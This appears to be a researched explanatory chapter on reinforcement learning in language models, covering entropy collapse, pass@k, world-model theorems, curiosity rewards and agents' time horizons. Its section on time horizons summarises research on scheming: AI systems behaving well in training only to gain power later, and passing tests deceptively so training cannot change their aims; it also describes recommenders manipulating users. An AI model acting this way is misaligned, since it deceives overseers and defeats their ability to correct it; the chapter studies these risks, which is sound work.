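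$$R=b-a\,e^{H}$$

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. Each reduction in the number of effective choices brings a proportional gain in accuracy, until the number reaches 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. Using only the first 36 steps, the team predicted the final accuracy of one family of models to within about 0.5 percentage points in maths and 1.9 in coding.

Entropy falls because training mostly strengthens what the model already does often. In a simplified model of training, with step size η, the change in entropy is approximately

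$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\left(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\right)$$

where π(a) is the probability of action a and A(a) is its *advantage*, how much better it does than the model's average. Suppose a model solves problems by algebra 80% of the time and by drawing a diagram 20% of the time. If algebra works better, training makes it more common and entropy falls. If the diagram works better, entropy rises at first. In the experiments the covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

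A higher discount factor wouldn't prevent this, because each answer is a complete episode. An unusual attempt that fails earns no credit for what it could have led to in later training. In the button game, by contrast, the model could use what it learned before the episode ended, which may be why training on it increased exploration.

Cui and colleagues found that adding a reward for entropy did not work well. They instead restricted how much training could update the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most. According to *Recipe*, part of the documentation for verl, the software they used, their methods raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.0 points over standard training and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 6.4. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, the larger model's score rose from 21.8% to 36.8%.

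*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage. It found that entropy is high at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse at judging how likely their answers were to be correct.

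Cui and colleagues caution that researchers using different models or data have seen entropy behave differently. They also attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

A model's average accuracy doesn't show how many different problems it can solve. For that, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

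$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves the first problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

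Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in maths, coding and visual problems. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition-level maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
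|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was nearly three times as accurate on the test problems in a single attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer of them when given 256 attempts. Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while most of the drop in problems solved with 256 attempts came later.

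On AIME 2024, an untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems when given many attempts. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find solutions more reliably but adds no new ones. The pattern was slightly less clear in a sample of about 50 coding problems, where the untrained model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the untrained model had not.

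With 256 attempts, a model might guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems that the untrained model solved, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

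The loss of entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When the team raised the randomness of the trained model's output until its entropy matched the original model's, the trained model solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the original.

Advocates of prolonged training, such as the 2025 ProRL team, reply that runs like these stop too early to show what reinforcement learning can do. The table gives some reason to doubt that more steps alone would help, since pass@256 fell throughout. But the number of attempts per problem may matter more. Common algorithms compare a model's attempts at the same problem with each other, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a solution on each attempt, eight attempts will include it 0.8% of the time and 32 attempts 3%. When Yue and colleagues raised the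 number from eight to 32, pass@k at large k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's. They leave open whether training on a larger scale could raise it above that level.

The order of the problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond the abilities it started with. Cui and colleagues' better scores don't settle the question, because they measure average accuracy, not how many problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

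One method, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Like Mentee, the weaker model learned from a teacher what it had not found by exploring on its own.

The narrowing matters more when someone can check the answers. A person who asks once and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one is better off with the trained model, but someone who has a reliable checker and can run 256 attempts may solve more problems with the original model.

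## Can an agent earn reward without understanding its environment?

A shop agent can earn good money by reordering lamps whenever fewer than 20 are left, with no model of why that works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this *competence without comprehension*. In a 2009 article on Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning", he argued that natural selection produces skilled organisms without understanding anything, and that Alan Turing showed that a computer can likewise calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought comprehension comes in degrees and is made of many smaller competences.

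Understanding is hard to test directly, but we can answer a narrower question, which is whether someone who sees only the agent's choices could work out how the environment responds to each action. If so, the agent's behaviour contains a world model, whether or not its designers built one in. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is still used loosely. Here it means an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

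### How choices can reveal a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have a model of its environment if it is good at a wide enough range of goals with many steps. Their agent has no reward function and instead chooses actions to meet a goal it is given. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal consists of several simple goals in a fixed order, and the number of simple goals is its *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives joined by "or". The agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

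Suppose a lamp in the shop window sells on 30% of days, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the agent's choices. She asks the agent to switch on either a green or a red light, then display the lamp on ten days. The agent meets its goal if it chose green and the lamp sells on at most k of those days, or if it chose red and the lamp sells on more than k. The agent can't influence the sales, so its only decision is which light to switch on.

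| k | Chance of at most k sales | Chance of more than k sales | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | green |

The best choice changes at k = 3, the median number of sales in ten days, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. She repeats this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

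An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose an alternative that is half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch on either light at k = 2 and k = 3, but only the better one at k = 1 and k = 4. The observer's estimate then lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

Each attempt adds two simple goals (take the action, get the outcome) and the light adds one, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. If p is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

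$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a 50% chance and an agent that never falls short (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 (25 attempts) and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001 (2,500 attempts). The bound is pessimistic for such an agent, because the median number of successes is always within one of the mean. The error over N attempts is therefore at most 1/N, or 0.04 and 0.0004 in these two cases.

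Even a poor agent must have a good model if it can pursue long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the bound on the model's error falls to 0.1 at depth 501. But the bound can be too loose for rare events. If the lamp has a 1% chance of catching fire, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice that probability, so an agent can meet the standard without learning that the risk exists.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the procedure still worked. Because these agents planned with an explicit model, the experiment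 tests the method of extracting a model, not the claim that a capable agent must have one.

### Why a short horizon needs no model

A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Suppose such an agent wants to sell a lamp today and charges 10 coins instead of 12. An observer learns that a sale is at least as likely at 10 coins as at 12, but can't tell whether the chances are 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%.

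The proof uses an environment in which the probability of reaching each next state is the same for every action. Any choice is then optimal, whatever that probability is, so an optimal myopic policy is compatible with every value from 0 to 1. Ruling out ties wouldn't change this much, because mixing a tiny share of the true probabilities into the shared ones makes the same choices optimal as in the real environment, while keeping the probabilities as close as one likes to any chosen value. The policy therefore shows which action is best for each immediate goal without limiting what any probability could be.

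A myopic agent may have an excellent world model, but its success isn't evidence of one. Success over a long horizon isn't enough evidence either if the agent has only one goal. If the reordering rule maximised profit for ten years, an observer would learn only that it did at least as well as the alternatives. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals, and its depth is the number of parts in a goal, not the number of time steps. A goal that must "eventually" be met has no deadline and no discount. Raising γ therefore doesn't by itself force an agent to learn a model.

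Richens and colleagues show that the policy contains the information in the agent's model of its environment, but they do not claim that the agent plans with this information or knows it in any deeper sense.

Their proof assumes that the number of states is finite, which excludes a shop whose capital can grow without limit, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes a fire that closes the shop for good. Finally, it assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

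*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the result requires δ below 0.5, because an agent that picks a light by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. For the outcome with a 50% chance and δ = 0, the error limit at depth 51 rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

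The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, and may achieve a goal without knowing it has. It only needs to know which light to switch on. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent to which every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

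Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the agent would rather aim for a sale on the first day (30%) than for four days in a row without one (24%), but would rather aim for three days without a sale (34%) than for a sale on the first day. If the agent is optimal, these two choices alone imply that the daily probability of a sale is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

### Good predictions from shortcuts

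A *shortcut* is a rule that works in the conditions an agent was trained in but fails in others. Sequence models are usually tested on whether their next step is valid, and this test can miss shortcuts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game where players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

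They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for trips between Manhattan intersections. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. Nearly 100% of the next turns each model predicted were legal. When the first model generated routes between new pairs of intersections, 97% were the shortest possible.

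To test whether the models had an underlying map, the team compared different routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations should be possible after each of these routes. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-wandering model scored 0.50. The test is strict because it counts any direction to which a model gives more than a 1% probability, even if the model would almost never choose it.

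The team also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest-route training trips averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of trips that long would include at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid.

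The random-wandering model more likely handled detours better because its training routes were varied than because it had more data or a larger network. It had more data than the other models and a far larger network than the shortest-route model. But the traffic model had an equally large network and about 11 times as many routes as the shortest-route model, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model did.

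These failures are consistent with the theorem. Reaching one destination is a goal of depth 1, and the models trained on shortest routes could do it reliably only when nothing disturbed them. The theorem applies to agents that succeed at long sequences of goals with alternatives, and nobody tested these models on those. It implies that an agent without an accurate map must fail at some of those goals, and the results with detours fit that.

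### Kepler's orbits and Newton's law

A harder question is whether a model that predicts accurately understands anything. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton could also explain the orbit's shape, using a law that also applies beyond orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a trained transformer is more like Kepler or Newton.

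They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. After training it further on forces in 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples of new systems. They found five different formulas, all wrong, and some didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

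In the board game Othello, models that nearly always made legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. They had kept roughly the information they needed to predict the next move. This resembles the myopic agent, which needs only a ranking of its immediate options, although predicting a move isn't the same as pursuing a goal.

The orbit model takes no actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But it would do well under the theorem's definition of a world model, which requires only accurate probabilities of the next state. A huge table of which states follow which, with their probabilities, would satisfy that definition. Vafa and colleagues also require a model to learn new tasks in a way that reflects the few quantities that determine what happens. An agent could therefore pass the first test, as Kepler would have, and fail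 the second. If understanding means having a model of *why* actions succeed, the theorem guarantees only part of it.

Some of the orbit model's failure came from its design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of a position from the model's representation of its symbol had an R² of only 0.86. Such an imprecise representation of distance makes it hard to learn a law that depends on distance.

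Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions in training, so the model learned to handle its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of Newton's forces. With short time steps, the last two positions determine the next one, and a model without the rest of the orbit can't simply continue the curve. The limit restricts how much of the past the model uses, not how far ahead an agent values reward. It also relies on the researchers knowing that recent positions are enough, which they might not know about an unfamiliar system.

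### Paying an agent to understand

An agent that can earn its reward from shortcuts has no incentive to learn more. A designer can add a *curiosity* reward, which the agent gets directly for learning. Because this reward is immediate, even a myopic agent has an incentive to explore.

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the errors of its own world model. If the model predicts $\hat x$ and the agent observes x, the reward could be

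$$r=(x-\hat x)^2$$

The agent earns the most reward where its model is least accurate. As the model improves there, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. In 2018, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues tested agents with a version of this reward and no other in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games. The agents still often made progress in the games, probably because advancing leads to new scenes, while dying returns the player to familiar ones.

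The scheme fails when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a shop agent can watch either a coin toss or a pattern of sales that it can learn. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, its best prediction for the coin is 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25 every day. Its error on the sales also starts at 0.25 but halves each day. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 25 for watching the coin and about 0.5 for studying the sales. Making the agent more patient by raising γ increases the coin's advantage.

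Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem. A common remedy is to predict only the features of the scene that help identify the agent's last action, which excludes things like leaves blowing in the wind. But this fails if the agent can produce the noise itself. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

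Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward *learning progress*, the fall in the model's error, instead of the error itself. If $e_t$ is the error after step t, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_{t-1}-e_t)=e_0-e_T$$

The coin now yields no reward, because the agent's error on it never falls. The sales pattern yields 0.25 in total, however long the agent studies it. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so without discounting the agent can't earn more by forgetting something and relearning it. It could if the designer rewarded improvements without penalizing setbacks.

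Measuring progress is also difficult, because noise can look like learning. Suppose the daily number of visitors varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 20. The true mean squared error of the best prediction is 400, but a ten-day average is typically off by about 180. If the designer compares successive averages and rewards only improvements, the agent earns about 100 per comparison without learning anything. Longer averages reduce this, but they also delay the reward.

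Rewarding learning progress can also make an agent give up too early. If sales follow the school calendar, the agent may need a full year of data before its predictions improve. Until then it earns no reward for studying sales, so it turns to easier subjects. Neither reward distinguishes useful knowledge from trivia. An agent can make steady progress in predicting the pigeons outside the shop, for example. Like the bonus for a full warehouse, a reward for understanding rewards a means to an end, so an agent may go on studying when it should be selling.

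The theorem suggests a less direct method: train the agent on many different goals that each take many steps, and reward only success. Watching a coin or a television then earns no reward unless it helps with a goal. The agent can't succeed at enough of these goals without learning how its environment responds, but what it must learn depends on which goals the designer sets. For example, if no goal involves selling lamps in December, the agent doesn't need to learn about Christmas.

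## Does a trained system keep the time horizon it was trained with?

A shop agent trained on 30-day episodes may still act as if day 31 matters. The discount factor γ and the episode length are settings of the training algorithm that affect how it changes the agent's network. An engineer can delete both after training without changing what the network does. Some agents do keep γ, such as planners that use it to compare possible futures each time they act, but a language model has no such setting.

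Suppose the shop sells only bread, which doesn't keep, so nothing the agent does in one month affects the next. An agent that aims to earn as much as possible by day 30 will act exactly like one with no deadline, and training rewards both equally. The difference appears only when the owner puts the agent in charge of a real shop, where on day 29 it can spend 200 coins on an oven that will earn 20 coins a day from day 31. Only the agent with no deadline would buy it.

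In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout argues that we shouldn't expect a trained system to aim at reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. The robot doesn't need to represent reward for this to work, let alone a rate at which to discount it. TurnTrout compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

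This argument applies to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. It doesn't apply to a system that searches possible futures for the one with the most reward, because such a system uses the reward function every time it acts. TurnTrout had not yet analysed how the argument changes when training starts from a pretrained language model.

### The period that training covers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether AI systems might behave well in training only in order to gain power later. He separates two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the stretch of time the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with one user. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch over which training penalizes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer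 than six months, because no update could reflect anything that happened after 1 July.

The incentivized episode can be longer than the intuitive one. When a language model is trained to predict text, it is rewarded not only for predicting the next token but also for computing information early that helps it predict later tokens. A designer who treated each token as a separate episode would wrongly conclude that the model has no reason to prepare for the rest of the sentence.

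The period whose events affect a trained system's choices can differ from the time horizon it was trained with. Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, which might learn to maximize gold coins over all time. Similarly, some people try to influence what happens in a trillion years, although evolution has been running for only a few billion years and can't have selected anyone for doing so.

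It isn't clear what units a system's horizon would be in. In training, a system may keep track of simulated steps, tokens or mouse clicks instead of hours. Thirty days in a simulated shop might take ten minutes. If the agent has learned to finish within 3,000 actions, those actions could take a week or a year in a real shop. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes it more likely that a system's aims will extend beyond the episode.

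Designers can also create a longer horizon on purpose by basing rewards on forecasts. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how AI systems might come to look beyond their training episodes, describes a system that adds features to a program. A programmer scores each feature as soon as it is added, by guessing how many users it will attract. The system may then learn to forecast user growth itself and choose features accordingly, planning months ahead even though each episode ends with the programmer's score.

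### How a longer horizon could arise unintended

Imitation is one possible source of a longer time horizon than the one a model was trained with. Language models first learn from text written by people who plan years ahead. If a user asks a model how a famous entrepreneur would run a business, the model may reproduce that person's long-term planning even if its later training rewarded only single replies. But the imitation may last only as long as the context prompts it, and the same model can imitate an impatient person a minute later. Training will also discourage long-term planning whenever it reduces reward within the episode. Imitation therefore explains how a model could act on a long horizon in one conversation better than it explains how a model could acquire a stable long horizon of its own.

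Another argument is that training may favour aims without a deadline because they are simpler. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example that "maximize stamps indefinitely" is shorter than "maximize stamps up until 11:59 pm today". However, an aim can be short-term without mentioning a deadline. Carlsmith points out that a model's only aim might be to give an honest reply, regardless of what the reply leads to.

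Training also discourages long-term aims that interfere with the task. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem but cares whether anyone ever solves it. It might spend the five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem this century, and training would penalize that. Designers can test for such aims by offering an agent fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and penalizing it if it accepts. This test becomes less reliable once a system understands how its training works, because a system with a long-term aim could refuse the offer to avoid being changed.

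Carlsmith also doubts that simplicity matters much. If a network has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as aims, it needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network, so a simpler aim could save very little.

Carlsmith compares this saving with the extra computation needed by a system that performs well in training only as a means to a later aim. Such a system has to work out that performing well serves its aim. If this takes ten of the 10,000 computing steps available for each input, it uses 0.1% of them. Even if a simpler aim saved a millionth of the parameters, far more than 50 bits, the fraction of computation used would be 1,000 times the fraction of parameters saved. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and it compares parameters with computing steps, which may not be equally valuable to a network.

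Training might also lengthen a system's time horizon because a longer one earns more reward. A system with a slightly wrong short-term aim loses some reward by pursuing it. If the system cared about the distant future, it might do exactly what training rewards to keep training from changing its aim. But training changes a network in small steps, each of which has to increase reward, and a slightly longer horizon may bring no benefit. Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and asks whether any tiny change to the man's brain would make him plan for the far future. Carlsmith doubts it, but doesn't rule out that training could find a path to a longer horizon in a network with a vast number of parameters.

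The remaining route is selection by an *outer loop*, a second process that compares the systems an inner loop is training. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 agents that collect stamps. The inner loop updates each agent every ten days, and every 50 days the outer loop replaces the worst 50 agents with copies of the best 50. An agent that gives up stamps early to collect more later can rank among the best 50, even if the inner loop never rewards that choice. Engineers do something similar when they try several training setups and keep the one that works best.

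Such selection may be too weak to matter. Keeping the best of eight training runs halves the options three times, while Carlsmith suggests that 100 updates by gradient descent, the usual inner loop, could halve them at least 100 times. An outer loop that selects thousands of times may be strong enough to matter, and researchers have tested one.

### Agents with γ = 0 that learned to invest

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built an environment where a fully myopic agent should never invest. At each step the agent either cooperates with its future self or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on what it did at the previous step:

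| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is worthwhile for any γ above 0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should always defect, and the researchers counted an agent as passing their test if it did.

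Each agent had a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The REINFORCE algorithm changed that number using only the current reward. Agents trained this way almost always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which engineers normally use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trained 10, 100 or 1,000 agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranked them by latest reward and replaced the bottom 20% with copies of agents from the top 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward function and γ were unchanged. Shorter intervals strengthened the effect because they gave the outer loop more chances to select.

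The effect appeared even when the outer loop selected agents after every single step, so a longer view can't be the whole explanation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the previous step too, and is now benefiting. A steady cooperator earns 0 while a steady defector earns −0.5, so the cooperator ranks higher on the current reward alone. To separate the two causes, the team used a different outer loop that adjusted agents to maximize their total reward over the last T steps. These agents cooperated only when T was more than one, which suggests that a longer view can also produce the effect.

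Agents can sometimes learn to cooperate without an outer loop. The team also tested Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the better one. With γ = 0 and no outer loop, 10 of 30 agents cooperated most of the time, and cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the agent started with one bad result from defecting already recorded and its previous action set to "cooperate". From an ordinary start, the agents always learned to defect.

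The 10 cooperating agents valued cooperating and defecting at about −0.07 each. Given the reward table, about 7% of their cooperative moves must have followed a defection, and about 57% of their defections must have followed another defection. They must therefore have cooperated about 86% of the time, which matches the 80–90% that the team observed. Defecting looks attractive after a run of cooperation, but repeated defection soon lowers its average reward, so the agent returns to cooperating.

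In a more realistic simulation, a system recommended news articles to ten types of user. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. A recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by learning what users liked or by making them easier to predict. Population-based training made recommenders more accurate sooner, but also made the users change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, while below 60% they changed users less.

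Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, in which the agents rotate through copies of the environment. If shop managers moved to a different shop every morning, a manager who restocked in the evening would help a rival and gain nothing in the ranking. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to its level without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten agents and selection at every step. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents settled on cooperation. The method didn't work for the recommenders, probably because the groups of users had grown different from one another, so an agent moving between them faced a different task each time.

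The experiment shows that training can select for effects further in the future than its discount factor suggests. In Carlsmith's terms, each step was an intuitive episode, but the incentivized episode was longer. An engineer who adds an automatic tuning tool to a myopic agent could lengthen its horizon in the same way without noticing. These agents had no plans or aims, so the experiment doesn't show a system coming to care about events too late to affect its training.

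### How patient language models say they are

A language model's training combines imitation of people, rewards for single replies and rewards for long tasks, so no single γ predicts its horizon. Researchers therefore measure the horizon through the model's behavior, often with questionnaires written for people. A common one has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Researchers use the answers to estimate k in the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay in days and a higher k means more impatience.

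One question offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. The two are worth the same when k is about 0.25, so someone who takes the $31 has a k above that. Other questions have different break-even points, and the researcher picks the k that fits the most answers. A sum loses half its value after a delay of 1/k days.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, from June 2026, reports several models' answers to this questionnaire and compares them with earlier results for people. The last two columns follow from the formula.

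| Who answered | k per day | Worth today of $100 in 60 days | Days until a sum loses half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $91 | 625 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0025 | $87 | 400 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $56 | 77 |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | $40 | 40 |

By this measure the models are five to eight times as patient as the human controls. *LLM economicus?*, an older paper, found the opposite, with every model discounting more steeply than people do, so the result may depend on the models or the questions. With only 27 questions, the test can't distinguish similar values of k very well, which may be why three of the models have exactly the same value.

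The same paper also used a more thorough method. For each question, the researchers raised or lowered the later sum until the model changed its answer, up to 20 times the sum on offer today. Qwen3 4B switched its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, and its median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire value and higher than the figure for people. At that rate, $100 in 60 days is worth $48 today. Qwen3 8B switched its answer on only eight questions.

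Asking Qwen3 4B to reason before answering made it look even less patient. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that money today "provides immediate access". That choice implies a k of at least 2.7. When the later sum was $85, it cited inflation as a reason not to wait a week. While playing a person dependent on heroin, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925. It gave almost the same argument for taking the money immediately both times.

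### Can a prompt change the preference?

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (September 2025) adapted experiments designed for people to measure how far a prompt can move a model's choices. It compared each model's answers under prompts that emphasized the future with its answers under prompts that emphasized the present, and called the difference the *manipulability of time orientation*. Two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasized the future, but adjusted only partially when the prompt described decision-makers with different identities or from different places. Models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also tended to favour the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

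A time horizon that shifts easily with the prompt is partly useful in an assistant, because a user who retires on Friday needs different advice from one with a ten-year plan. But it also means that a single measured value of the discount rate k describes the model together with the prompt used to measure it.

Role-play has less predictable effects. When the June 2026 team prompted models to answer as a person dependent on heroin, k rose by about 60% for both Qwen3 models on the standard questionnaire. Among people, the heroin group's k was about twice that of the controls. But when Qwen3 8B reasoned first, the same role led it to choose the later reward on 22 of 27 questions. Its reasoning included the idea that waiting might help it stay focused on recovery. It once chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

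Answers like these suggest that the model was drawing on what people write about addiction and self-control. The standard questionnaire has a similar weakness. Psychologists have used it for decades, so a model may have been trained on its questions, typical answers and advice to be patient. If Qwen3 4B were partly recalling this material, we'd expect the low k it showed on the standard questions and the much higher k on altered ones. But a model with no stable preference could give the same results without recalling anything.

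A better test would use new sums, currencies and delays with the same break-even values of k. A model that applies a discount rate should give the same answers, but one that has memorized the questionnaire may not. Even then, the money is imaginary, so the model loses nothing by choosing the larger, later sum.

### A signal for time inside one model

The June 2026 researchers also looked for the source of these preferences inside one small model, a version of Qwen3 4B that answers without first writing out its reasoning. They used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from a run with one prompt into a run with another to see whether the choice changes. This and other methods pointed to the middle and upper layers (17 to 35), particularly a component in layer 24. A simple classifier using activity from layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term preference with 99.2% accuracy.

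When the prompt stated a deadline, the model's internal activity represented deadlines in order of length, from seconds to centuries. Just before the reply began, this graded signal turned into a choice between the short-term and long-term options.

The team could also shift the model's choice toward either option by adding a fixed pattern to its activity, a method called *steering*. Steering at layer 22 made the long-term option about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one. Stronger steering made the text worse. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. It had only a weak effect at layer 26, even though the classifier read the preference most accurately there.

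The model's choices weren't sensible, despite its orderly internal signal. The team asked it to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one, two or five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time. It mostly chose by position, and changed its answer in at least 94% of cases when the team swapped the order of the options. Of the 30 models given this test, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models seemed to do so by using a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines.

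### Stated patience and conduct

A model that says it would wait for a larger reward may still act short-sightedly when it has to plan. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning works like a greedy policy, because at each point the model picks whichever next step looks best. They tested this on questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts. The model, which was Llama 3.1 8B in most tests, had a map that always contained a correct path, so missing information couldn't explain its failures.

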